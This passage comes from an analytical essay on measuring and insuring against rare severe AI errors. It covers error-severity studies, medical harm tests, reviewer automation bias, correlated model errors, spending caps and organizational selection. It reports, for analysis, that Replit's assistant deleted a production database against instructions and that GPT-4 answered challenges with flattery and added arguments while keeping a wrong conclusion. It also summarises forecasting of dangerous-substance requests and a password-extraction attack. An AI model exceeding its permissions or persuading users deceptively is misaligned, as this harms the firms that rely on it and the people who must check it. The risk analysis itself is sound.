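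In Wang's clearest example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 0.586, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. If these slopes held along the whole scale, errors two points worse would be about 20 times rarer for DeepSeek (10^1.31) and about 175 times rarer for Ministral (10^2.244).

### Checking the clearest example

The error counts behind these slopes do not show such a difference. Wang reports them as rates per million questions, based on about 4,000 questions per model.

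| Severity of at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (any error) | 587,000 | 586,000 |
| 1.5 | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek and Ministral each made errors of severity 3 or more in 17 answers. Errors of at least 2.5 were about 53 times rarer than errors of at least 0.5 for DeepSeek and 32 times rarer for Ministral, although the slopes imply a larger drop for Ministral.

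The slopes differ so much because they describe different parts of the scale. Wang's procedure sets a minimum severity for each model, 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral, and ignores the errors below it. With a minimum of 0.5, Ministral's slope is 0.534, lower than DeepSeek's. With a minimum of 2.5, Wang's formula gives DeepSeek a slope of about 0.93, below Ministral's 1.12. But these last two slopes are estimated from 44 and 73 errors, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

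The broader claim that error rates do not capture differences in severity has better support. Wang also compared how often models with similar error rates made major errors (severity 3 or more) and found significant differences in 58 pairs. This comparison does not require a slope. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B was wrong less often than the larger Llama-3.1-8B (45% compared with 61%) but made about five times as many major errors. Some of that gap may come from the grading, because one of the two AI judges often failed to score the smaller models' answers.

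Severe errors also tend to differ in kind from mild ones. Human raters classified 71% of the mildest errors as failures to retrieve a fact and none as inventions. They classified 39% of the most severe errors as inventions.

### Do the scores have a heavy tail?

Wang calls the distributions heavy-tailed, but uses the term loosely, since a scale that stops at 4 cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Wang counts a model as heavy-tailed if some other curve fits its scores better than an exponential one, which was true of 17 of the 21 models. But a model can also meet this criterion because its severe errors become rarer faster than an exponential curve predicts, which is the opposite of a heavy tail.

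For DeepSeek and Ministral, errors become rarer with severity faster than an exponential curve would predict. Raising the severity threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 makes DeepSeek's errors 4 times rarer. Raising it to 2.5 makes them another 14 times rarer, and raising it to 3.5 another 22 times. For Ministral, the factors are 3, 11 and 24. An exponential curve would give the same factor at each step, and a heavy tail would give shrinking factors. The severity scale's ceiling at 4 explains only a small part of the growth in these factors. None of the 21 models was best described by a power law.

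### Noisy judges and failed predictions

Wang relied mainly on AI judges, which often disagreed. Two of them scored each answer, and a third scored it if the first two differed by more than a point. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.37 for single AI judges and 0.55 for the average of two. Three human experts who scored 519 of the answers agreed much more closely, at 0.85 for their average.

The AI judges were also too harsh. A person reviewed 340 answers that the judges had scored 2 and found that about a third deserved at most 0.5. In a check of 100 answers, a person agreed with fewer than one in five of the judges' scores of 2.5 or more. Severe errors may therefore be several times rarer than the table shows.

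The figure of 85 pairs comes from human scores and falls to 31 with the AI judges' scores. The human ratings that Wang describes in detail cover only about 35 answers from each of 15 models, which is too few to estimate slopes precisely. Wang also refers to 186,521 human-consensus scores, but says little about how people produced them.

Wang set criteria for success in advance and reports the ones he missed. He tried to predict each model's major errors on hard questions from its errors on easy ones. The predicted and actual numbers had a rank correlation of 0.44, against a target of 0.75. Only 4 of the 21 predictions came within a factor of 1.5, and the other 17 were too low. A second test merged some of the nine severity levels and ranked the models by slope again. With seven levels, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original, and with five it had almost none. A firm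 should not use the ranking to choose a supplier, because it depends on half-point distinctions in severity.

The estimated effect of model size is just as unstable, and its direction depends on how the minimum severity is set. When Wang's procedure set a separate minimum for each model, larger models tended to have shallower slopes (a correlation of −0.56). When every model had the same minimum, larger models tended to have steeper slopes (a correlation of about +0.8). Wang argues that both results are real, because larger models make fewer small slips while inventions account for more of their remaining errors. I suspect that the separate minimums produced much of the negative correlation. The two lowest slopes in that comparison belong to large models with a minimum of 0.5, while most of the other models had a higher minimum.

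The study also leaves out the systems that many firms now buy, because Wang tested no proprietary models and no models that reason at length before answering. The errors of a model that gets more than half of its questions wrong may also be a poor guide to the rare errors of one that gets nearly everything right.

### From severity scores to losses

Even perfect severity scores would not give the distribution of losses, which also depends on how cost rises with severity. Suppose the probability that an error has a severity of at least m falls exponentially, in proportion to 10^(−bm). If each point of severity adds $10,000 to the cost of an error, the probability of large losses also falls exponentially, so losses have no heavy tail.

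Now suppose that each point multiplies the cost by k. An error of severity m then costs L = c × k^m, where c is a constant. For the loss to be at least x, the severity must be at least log₁₀(x/c) / log₁₀ k. Putting this in place of m gives

P(L ≥ x) ∝ x^(−b / log₁₀ k)

This is a power law with a tail index of b / log₁₀ k. If each point multiplies the loss from an error by ten, log₁₀ k is 1 and the tail index equals b. Losses would then have an infinite mean at a slope of 0.655, and a finite mean but infinite variance at a slope of 1.122. If each point only doubled the loss, the tail indices would be about 2.2 and 3.7, and the mean and variance would be finite for both slopes.

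Seismologists can take this step because earthquake magnitude is logarithmic by definition, and each point means ten times the ground motion. Wang's severity points have no such link to cost. The scale also stops at 4, so even if each point meant ten times the cost, the worst errors would cost about 3,200 times as much as the mildest, and the formula could not describe anything larger. In the court cases, lawyers paid anything from nothing to more than $100,000 for the same kind of error, filing an invented ruling.

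Losses can also have a power-law tail because of the work itself. Suppose that each task puts an amount V at stake, and that an error destroys a fraction S of it. If S does not depend on V, and P(V ≥ x) ∝ x^(−a) for large x, then

P(S × V ≥ x) ∝ (average of S^a) × x^(−a)

The losses have the same tail index as the stakes. Switching to an AI system with milder errors lowers the average of S^a, which makes large losses of every size rarer by the same factor but leaves the tail index unchanged. If the index is 1, a system that destroys 5% of the value on average instead of 10% halves the chance of a loss above any given large size. A firm that kept AI away from its largest contracts would remove the part of the tail that comes from them.

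### Severe errors in office work and medicine

In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took work by GPT-5 that experts had judged worse than a human professional's and asked other experts how bad it was. They rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. They rated about 26% unfit for use but not dangerous. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases the second expert preferred GPT-5's version.

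GPT-5 beat the professional on 39% of tasks, so it lost at most 61%. The catastrophic ratings therefore amount to less than 2% of all tasks. The true share of tasks with catastrophic errors could be higher, because nobody graded the severity of mistakes in work that won or tied.

Mistakes this rare can still determine whether AI saves money. The average task took $361 of a professional's time. The team estimates that having GPT-5 try first, and redoing the work if it fell short, saved about $55 per task. This estimate, they acknowledge, leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If a reviewer missed one such mistake in every 500 tasks, and each cost $27,500, the saving would disappear.

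Tests of AI on medical cases find more severe errors. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tests 20 general AI models and 4 clinical tools on 1,100 cases in which a primary care doctor consults a specialist. Each of the 4,249 possible actions has three expert ratings. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools did better than the general models.

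More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard to catch. A reviewer can find an invented ruling by looking up its citation, but a doctor could check every recommendation in an answer, find each one sensible, and not notice that an urgent test was missing.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which describes a panel of AI models for grading medical answers, cites an evaluation in which physicians found 5% to 13% of chatbot responses to real patient questions unsafe. It also cites a study in which AI judges barely agreed with one another on absolute scores, although each judge's own scores were consistent. A panel of such judges might still rank systems sensibly, but its estimate of how many answers are dangerous would depend on which judges were on it.

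| Source | What graders assessed | Share with the worst grades |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Answers to factual questions | 0.3% to 6.3% scored 3 or more, depending on the model |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | GPT-5's work that lost to a professional's | About 3% catastrophic |
| *First, do NOHARM* | Advice on medical consultations | Up to 24.6% with potential for severe harm |
| Evaluation cited in *No-Harm-Jury* | Chatbot responses to patients | 5% to 13% unsafe |

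These shares do not show which kind of work is most dangerous, because the definitions and the difficulty of the tasks differ. They also cannot show how heavy the tail is, because each groups together all errors beyond some threshold. An error that delays a patient's recovery by a month may count the same as one that kills the patient.

### Fewer incidents per use, but larger ones?

Data from deployed AI systems are scarcer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares growth in AI incidents with growth in AI use. Its incident index combines public incident reports, lawsuits and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of accounts banned. Its usage index combines numbers of users and messages, the amount of text processed and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents nearly quadrupled while use grew about nineteenfold, so incidents per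 unit of use fell by about 80%.

Removing any one data source does not change the direction of this result. But the result is based on three annual figures, and the incident index mixes actual harm with misuse that the AI companies blocked. Firms also have good reasons to keep their AI failures private. Trout and colleagues acknowledge these problems and do not claim to have measured an absolute incident rate.

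They also argue that the worst losses are growing. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought wrongful-death suits against the makers of chatbots.

A few cases cannot show that the tail is getting heavier. The largest loss so far tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if the distribution stays the same. With a tail index of 1, four times as many incidents would make the largest loss about four times as big. That is far too little to explain the jump from one passenger's refund to tens of millions of dollars. But Trout and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations, and some of the losses are only claimed. A simpler explanation than a change in the errors is that people now use AI where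 more is at stake.

AI failures can be correlated across firms. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could harm thousands of firms at once. Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1,000 to an AI error this year. If the errors are independent, the total loss averages $10,000 and will rarely exceed $20,000. If all the errors come from a single defect in a shared model, the average is still $10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the total is $1 million. An insurer that covers all the firms therefore faces a much greater risk of a very large loss, even though each firm's own risk is the same.

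The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also did the analysis behind the incident figures, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers. These companies stand to gain if businesses see AI agents as risky enough to need insurance and safe enough to get it. Other co-authors work for universities and AI developers, and most of them do not necessarily endorse every claim.

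### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast these failures from near misses. A model that answers a request safely may still have a small chance, p, of answering it dangerously. Researchers can estimate p by repeating the request many times. They can also calculate the chance of a specific dangerous answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each next piece of text.

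Jones and colleagues convert each request's p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For each of the ten highest scores in the test, they estimate the fraction of requests that score at least that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts that for many distributions the logarithm of this fraction falls roughly in a straight line at the highest scores. The researchers fit this line and extend it to much rarer requests.

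Suppose that one request in 100 has a p of at least 1 in 100 million, and one request in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four. On the straight line, it halves again each time the number of requests grows tenfold, so the riskiest of 10,000 requests would have a p of about 1 in 100, and the riskiest of 100,000 a p of about 1 in 10. A developer who tested 1,000 requests would almost certainly see no failure, even though 100,000 requests would probably include one that fails about one time in ten.

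The researchers tested this method on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their main tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, underestimated it 72% of the time.

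The forecasts depend on the test containing the same kinds of requests as actual use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that if the most dangerous kind of request is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other requests, and the forecast can be much too low. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast how likely each of eleven models was to begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven.

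Wang's prediction failed for a similar reason. Hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and results on the easy questions did not show how many more. A company that tests an AI agent on routine orders may learn little about how it handles a disputed one.

Jones and colleagues forecast how likely a chosen failure is. A firm could use their method for a failure it can describe in advance, such as the deletion of customer records, but it would have to estimate the cost separately. The firm would get no warning of a failure that nobody had thought to test for.

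### People also cause heavy-tailed losses

Firms suffered rare, enormous losses long before generative AI. Chen and Wang, for example, report tail indices of 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses. A bank that replaces clerks with AI agents therefore already has a heavy tail of losses, and it needs to know whether the agents would make the tail heavier or lighter.

The slopes in ERRORQUAKE range from 0.57 to 1.31, almost the same as the banks' indices. The two are comparable only if each point of severity makes an error ten times more expensive, which nobody has shown, so the similarity does not yet answer the question.

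The bank figures also cover losses that occurred despite supervisors, audits and approval limits, while most of the AI tests score unchecked answers. An AI system could make more severe errors than a clerk and still cause smaller losses if its errors were easier to catch, and the reverse could happen if they were harder to catch.

A fair comparison would give the same tasks to people and AI systems, apply the same checks to both, and record the eventual consequences of every error. GDPval included a professional's version of every task, but experts rated the severity of errors only in the GPT-5 work that lost to the professional's. An easy first step would be to have experts rate the professionals' work in the same way, without knowing who had produced it. This would show whether experienced people also make catastrophic mistakes on one or two tasks in a hundred.

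Comparing the tails would take far more data. With n large losses, the standard error of an estimated tail index a is about a/√n. Researchers would need about 400 large losses from people and another 400 from AI systems to reliably tell an index of 0.9, where the mean loss is infinite, from an index of 1.1, where it is finite. If one task in 1,000 led to a large loss, each group would have to complete 400,000 tasks. Large banks and insurers might collect this much data from their ordinary work if their staff recorded whether a person or an AI system made each error.

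## The cost of catching rare severe errors

A firm can guard against rare severe errors before it has enough data to measure them. It can have people check the AI's work, send uncertain cases to staff, consult a second model, or limit the damage a single mistake can do. Some of these measures cost money on every task, even though a severe error may not occur for years.

### When a review pays

Suppose a task has a chance p of containing a severe error, which would cost L. A reviewer catches the error with probability d, and each review costs c. The review pays on average if

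p × d × L > c

For performer B in the opening section, p is 1 in 100,000 and L is $900,000, so severe errors cost $9 per task on average. B's small errors add $1. Even a reviewer who caught every error would save only $10 per task, so a $30 review would cost more than it saved.

The owners may still want the review if a severe error would end the firm, because they would lose its future profits too. L is then the value of the whole business to them. A $30 review that catches every severe error is worth buying if the business is worth more than $3 million. If the review catches only half of them, the business has to be worth more than $6 million. But a business worth that much could often borrow enough to survive a $900,000 loss, and then the review would not be worth its price.

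Reviewing only the riskiest tasks is much cheaper. If staff could pick out 1% of tasks that contain half of B's severe errors, each of those tasks would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of such an error and an average loss of $450, well above the $30 cost of a review. A firm with 10,000 tasks a year would spend $3,000 on reviews instead of $300,000, and could avoid up to half of its severe errors.

A quick check can also pay where a thorough one does not. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. If a reviewer's time costs w dollars a minute and repairs cost little, the best length of check in this model is

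t = κ × ln(pL / κw)

When checking costs $1 a minute and κ is 5 minutes, the best check of B's work lasts about 3 minutes. It costs $2.94 and catches 44% of severe errors, which saves $4 per task.

In this model, a better AI system does not necessarily make the firm safer. If B's severe errors were ten times as common, the best check would last about 14 minutes, and one severe error per 180,000 tasks would still get through. Improving the AI saves the reviewer time, but the number of severe errors that get through does not fall until the AI makes them too rarely for checking to be worthwhile. To be 95% confident that the AI had reached that point, the firm would need about 540,000 checked tasks without a severe error.

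Thorough review of professional work takes a lot of time. Lijo notes that experts took 109 minutes on average to review a GDPval task and 404 minutes to do one from scratch. If somebody reviewed every output, GPT-5 could therefore speed up this work at most about 3.6 times. Skipping the review makes sense only if mistakes do little damage. In the BCG business case, Lijo calculates that GPT-4 was worth using only if a consultant could correct a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

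### How well people catch AI errors

People often follow wrong advice from an automated system when they could have done better without it, a tendency known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, their scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

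In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 31 times. Doctors kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The doctors judged the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they already believed the AI's answer. Either way, a reviewer is most likely to accept the errors that look well sourced.

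Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

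Other specialists have done much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120, and the pathologists harmfully adopted its errors in only 12. Catch rates vary so much between kinds of work that a firm would have to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors.

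Asking the AI to justify its answer is a poor way to check it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a follow-up to the consultant experiment, based on 4,339 prompts from 72 BCG consultants. When consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, its replies added statistics supporting the same conclusion. After further challenges, the replies included apologies and flattery, then a wider range of arguments, but the conclusion did not change. Walsh does not report how many consultants these replies persuaded, and newer models may respond differently. But wrong answers written with GPT-4 had already impressed the graders in the original experiment, and the researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat.

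### Vigilance when errors are rare

Errors were common in most of these experiments. The Pakistani doctors given flawed advice encountered errors in half of their cases, and the radiologists encountered them in 12 of their last 40 mammograms. By contrast, someone who reviewed 10,000 of B's tasks a year would encounter a severe error about once a decade.

People tend to miss things that rarely appear. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzes millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about luggage screening, and describes players' detection of the rarest items as "disturbingly poor". The paper compares these items to a sign of breast cancer that appears in fewer than 1 in 2,000 mammograms. A rate of 1 in 2,000 is still 50 times B's rate of severe errors.

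As a system becomes more accurate, its remaining errors can also become harder to catch. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people reviewed boxes that a mock AI system had supposedly drawn around target letters. As the system's accuracy rose, people did better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. Medical experiments may therefore overstate how well reviewers would do in ordinary work. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that a test set with extra cancers may make readers more vigilant than they are in routine screening.

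Some of this inattention is reasonable. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked AI output less when the stakes were low or time was short, and under Lijo's formula, checks should also be shorter when errors are rarer. But an employee who would get only a reprimand for missing a severe error has less reason to look for it than a firm that would lose $900,000.

One interviewee became more careful after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. A firm could get a similar effect by planting known errors in the work it sends to reviewers. Planting errors would keep reviewers in practice and let the firm measure what share of them reviewers catch.

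AI reviewers can also check too little, even though they don't get bored. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions stated the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When the instructions said the rate was 3%, the model checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Also telling the model to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. A firm that estimated B's losses from a short trial could easily give its reviewers an equally misleading estimate.

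### Handing over uncertain tasks

Abstention means an AI system passes a task to a person when it is unsure. The system's coverage is the share of tasks it keeps. If the firm requires the system to be more confident before keeping a task, coverage falls, and the error rate on the tasks it keeps should fall too.

Systems with similar accuracy can differ in how much of their work people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach 76% reliability. At $30 a review, the difference comes to about $2.90 per task.

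Suppose B hands over the 10% of tasks on which it is least confident, and a person checks each for $30. This costs an average of $3 per task, so it pays for itself only if those tasks contain at least a third of the severe errors. GPT-5.5's discrimination score on airline requests was 0.72. If B's confidence separated its severe errors from its other work equally well, and followed a bell curve of the same width for both, the 10% would contain about 32% of the severe errors, just short of breaking even. Handing over only 1% of tasks would pay for itself but catch only about 7% of the severe errors.

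Abstention does not catch errors the system makes with high confidence. If the AI invents a ruling and reports 99% confidence in it, staff won't review it unless the firm sets the confidence threshold so high that they review nearly everything.

The person who takes over may also adopt the AI's mistake. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI system had low confidence. Seeing the AI's leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right. Their accuracy did not improve significantly on the 76 it got wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

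### Second opinions from other models

Redundancy means checking the same work more than once. If three independent checks each miss 10% of severe errors, only 0.1% get past all three. But if half of each check's misses are errors that none of the checks can detect, the three together miss about 5%, fifty times as many, and a hundred such checks would still miss about 5%.

AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

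| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 71 | 349 |
| Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected by chance | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A firm that buys the two best models to check each other may therefore get two that tend to make similar errors. Some of the agreement could come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead even unrelated models, but this would not make the second model a better check. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

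A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A firm could instead send a lawyer every question on which any model disagreed. At most 1.6% of questions would then get a unanimous wrong answer and go unchecked. The lawyer might have a lot to read, though, since one weak model could cause most of the disagreements.

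Averaging numerical estimates has the same weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. If the errors are equally large, averaging three such forecasts reduces the error variance by about 15%, compared with 67% for independent errors. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

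A person and an AI system might make a better pair because they fail in different ways. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that they lose this advantage when the person defers to the AI, and keep most of it when the AI checks the person's work.

Other models can also help people judge an AI system's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 doctors consulted ChatGPT-5.1. Some also saw its test accuracy and a traffic light based on how three models from different families rated its advice. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. But the researchers had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason to expect the three models to make the same ones. The models might miss more of the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own.

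### Training a model to fail predictably

To choose sensibly among these measures, a firm needs some idea of how often severe errors occur. Jones and colleagues' forecasts from near misses can be much too low, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make such forecasts more accurate. They repeatedly split a collection of tasks into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for actual use. They forecast the worst results in the larger set from the small one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

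In a password game, a small language model is told never to reveal a password. Only 0.32% of requests use a particularly effective attack, so a test of 44 requests usually contains none, while a set of 891 usually contains at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which means the typical error fell by a factor of about eight. Training the model simply to leak less reduced the worst risk about as much, but cut the squared error by a factor of less than six.

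In another experiment, an agent had to cross grids that occasionally contained many traps. The new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to perform well cut it by a factor of 15. After a further statistical correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

Both settings are toy problems, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. On real user prompts marked as toxic, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The method also needs a large set of training tasks that includes the rare, dangerous kinds. An AI developer might have such a set, but most firms that license a model would not, and they usually can't retrain the model this way.

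### Limiting the damage from one error

Review, abstention and redundancy make severe errors rarer, but they do not limit the loss from one that gets through. Suppose that losses follow a power law with a tail index of 1, starting at $1,000. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors of every size makes large losses ten times rarer, but the mean loss per remaining error is still infinite. If the firm caps each loss at M dollars instead, the mean becomes

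1,000 × (1 + ln(M / 1,000))

With a cap of $50,000, this is about $4,900.

A firm could cap an AI purchasing agent's bank account at $50,000. Suppose that one task in 100 needs more than this, and a person does that task at an extra cost of $100. The cap then costs an average of $1 per task. The table compares the cap with review for a firm that has $500,000 of capital and gives B 10,000 tasks a year. The 30-minute review appears twice, once with the catch rate from Lijo's formula and once with a rate close to that of the dermatology doctors. The figures exclude B's small errors and any severe errors by the person.

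| Measure | Cost per task | Remaining severe losses per task | Chance of ruin within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $9.00 | 63% |
| 3-minute check that catches 44% | $2.94 | $5.00 | 43% |
| 30-minute review that catches 65% | $30 | $3.15 | 30% |
| 30-minute review that catches 99.8% | $30 | $0.02 | 0.2% |
| $50,000 cap | $1 | $0.50 | Close to zero |

A spending cap works even if nobody notices the error, so it suits rare failures much better than a tired reviewer does. But it has to cover total spending as well as single payments, or an agent could repeat a $50,000 mistake twenty times. The bank, or other software that the agent cannot change, should enforce the limit, because an agent may not follow instructions, as when Replit's assistant deleted the production database after being told not to.

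Backups similarly limit data loss. If a firm copies its database every hour to a place the agent cannot reach, a deletion makes it lose at most an hour of work, plus the time it takes to restore the copy. Delays can make other actions reversible, for example if the firm holds payments for a day before sending them. A delay only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time, so it still depends partly on review.

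Many firms already limit how long an agent can run without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before someone intervenes. This limits how long an error can spread, although a single step can be enough to delete a database.

These limits work best for money and data under the firm's control. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that restoring a system may not undo consequences outside it. A firm can restore a deleted customer file, but it can't recall a confidential file that the agent has emailed to a competitor. And if an assistant records an appeal deadline as one day later than it is, no spending cap or backup will restore the client's right to appeal, so the law firm still needs someone to check the date.

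## Whether selection among organizations rewards low variance

Reviews, backups and spending caps narrow the range of a firm's results, usually at some cost. A firm that uses them may or may not outlast a rival that doesn't, depending on what their market rewards. Hannan and Freeman's *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) makes the best-known argument that selection favors steady organizations.

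### The argument for reliable organizations

Hannan and Freeman begin by arguing that an organization can produce work of consistent quality over time, which a temporary group of people can't. A group of friends might build one good house, but an established builder can deliver houses of about the same quality year after year. Clients, investors and potential members may value this dependability more than efficiency, and may pay a high price to know that something of a minimum quality will be available when they need it. For example, a factory that has to stop whenever a part is missing may prefer a supplier that always delivers in five days to one that averages four but sometimes takes nine.

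Reliability in this sense means low variance, regardless of the average. A restaurant that serves mediocre food every night is more reliable than one whose food is usually excellent but sometimes terrible.

Clients and investors also want organizations to be accountable, meaning able to document how they used their resources and reached their decisions. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) give the example of a care provider that can show its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment.

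Reliability and accountability require a reproducible structure, meaning roles, rules and lines of authority that stay much the same from day to day. Staff can't perform consistently if they have to keep working out who does what. Kelly and Amburgey explain that formal goals and standard routines provide this stability. But the same stability makes an organization hard to change, which Hannan and Freeman call structural inertia. They conclude that selection favors organizations with high inertia because it favors reliability and accountability, which depend on stable structures.

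Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) formalized this claim in *The evolution of inertia*. They prove that, under their assumptions, the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population of organizations, one that no newcomers join. The pressure toward inertia is stronger when organizations are more intricate and when their structure is harder to see.

The weakest step in Hannan and Freeman's 1984 argument is the first, the assumption that selection favors reliability. They support it mainly by comparing organizations with temporary groups, which doesn't show that the steadier of two established firms is more likely to survive. Low variance can help or hurt a firm, depending on how its results affect its survival and growth.

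### A minimum standard

Suppose a firm's yearly results follow a bell curve, and the firm fails if its result for a year falls below some minimum, such as the profit it needs to repay its debts. The table compares firms whose average result is one unit above or below the minimum, with a standard deviation of either 0.5 or 1. The ten-year figures assume that each year's result is independent of the others.

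| | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average above the minimum: fails in a given year | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Average above the minimum: survives ten years | 79% | 18% |
| Average below the minimum: survives a given year | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Average below the minimum: survives ten years | Almost never | Almost never |

Variance is dangerous for a firm whose average performance is above the minimum it needs to survive. Doubling the standard deviation raises its risk of failure in any one year from 2.3% to about 16%. To bring the risk back to 2.3%, the firm would also have to double its margin above the minimum.

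Higher variance can help a firm whose average performance is too low, because the firm survives only if it has an unusually good year. It therefore has a reason to gamble, for example by replacing its staff with a cheap but erratic AI system. Even if the gamble succeeds, the firm will need another lucky year immediately afterward unless it uses the first to raise its average or build up capital.

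Hannan and Freeman's premise works well under this rule if most organizations are above the minimum. That seems a reasonable assumption for established firms, since those below the minimum tend to disappear. It is less safe for new firms, many of which haven't yet found a way to make money.

### Variation between tasks and between years

Variation in the quality of individual tasks doesn't necessarily make a firm's annual results vary much. Suppose the cost of mistakes on each task has a standard deviation of $500, and a firm does 10,000 independent tasks a year. Costs above and below the average mostly cancel out, so the annual cost has a standard deviation of $500 × √10,000, or $50,000. This variation is very unlikely to cause the failure of a firm that expects to finish the year $1 million above the point of failure.

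The cancellation depends on the errors being independent. If the costs of any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation for n tasks is

$500 × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With a correlation of only 0.01 between errors, the annual standard deviation rises from $50,000 to about $500,000. The firm's $1 million margin is then only two standard deviations, which gives it about a 2.3% chance of failing each year. An AI system could easily produce a correlation of this size, because one misunderstanding of a tax rule can affect every return it prepares that year, whereas a hundred accountants would misunderstand different rules.

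Errors could average out across a firm's 10,000 tax returns and leave its profits very steady, but a client with one return gets only one result. The firm could therefore still lose clients who can't tolerate the occasional bad return. Hannan and Freeman's argument involves both variance in the quality of the service, which matters to clients, and variance in the firm's overall results, which matters to investors.

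### Compounding growth

A firm that reinvests its profits grows by a percentage of its current size. Variance slows this kind of growth even if the firm never comes close to failing. A firm that shrinks by 50% one year and grows by 50% the next has an average growth rate of zero, but ends up a quarter smaller than it started.

For modest ups and downs, the long-run growth rate is roughly

average growth − variance / 2

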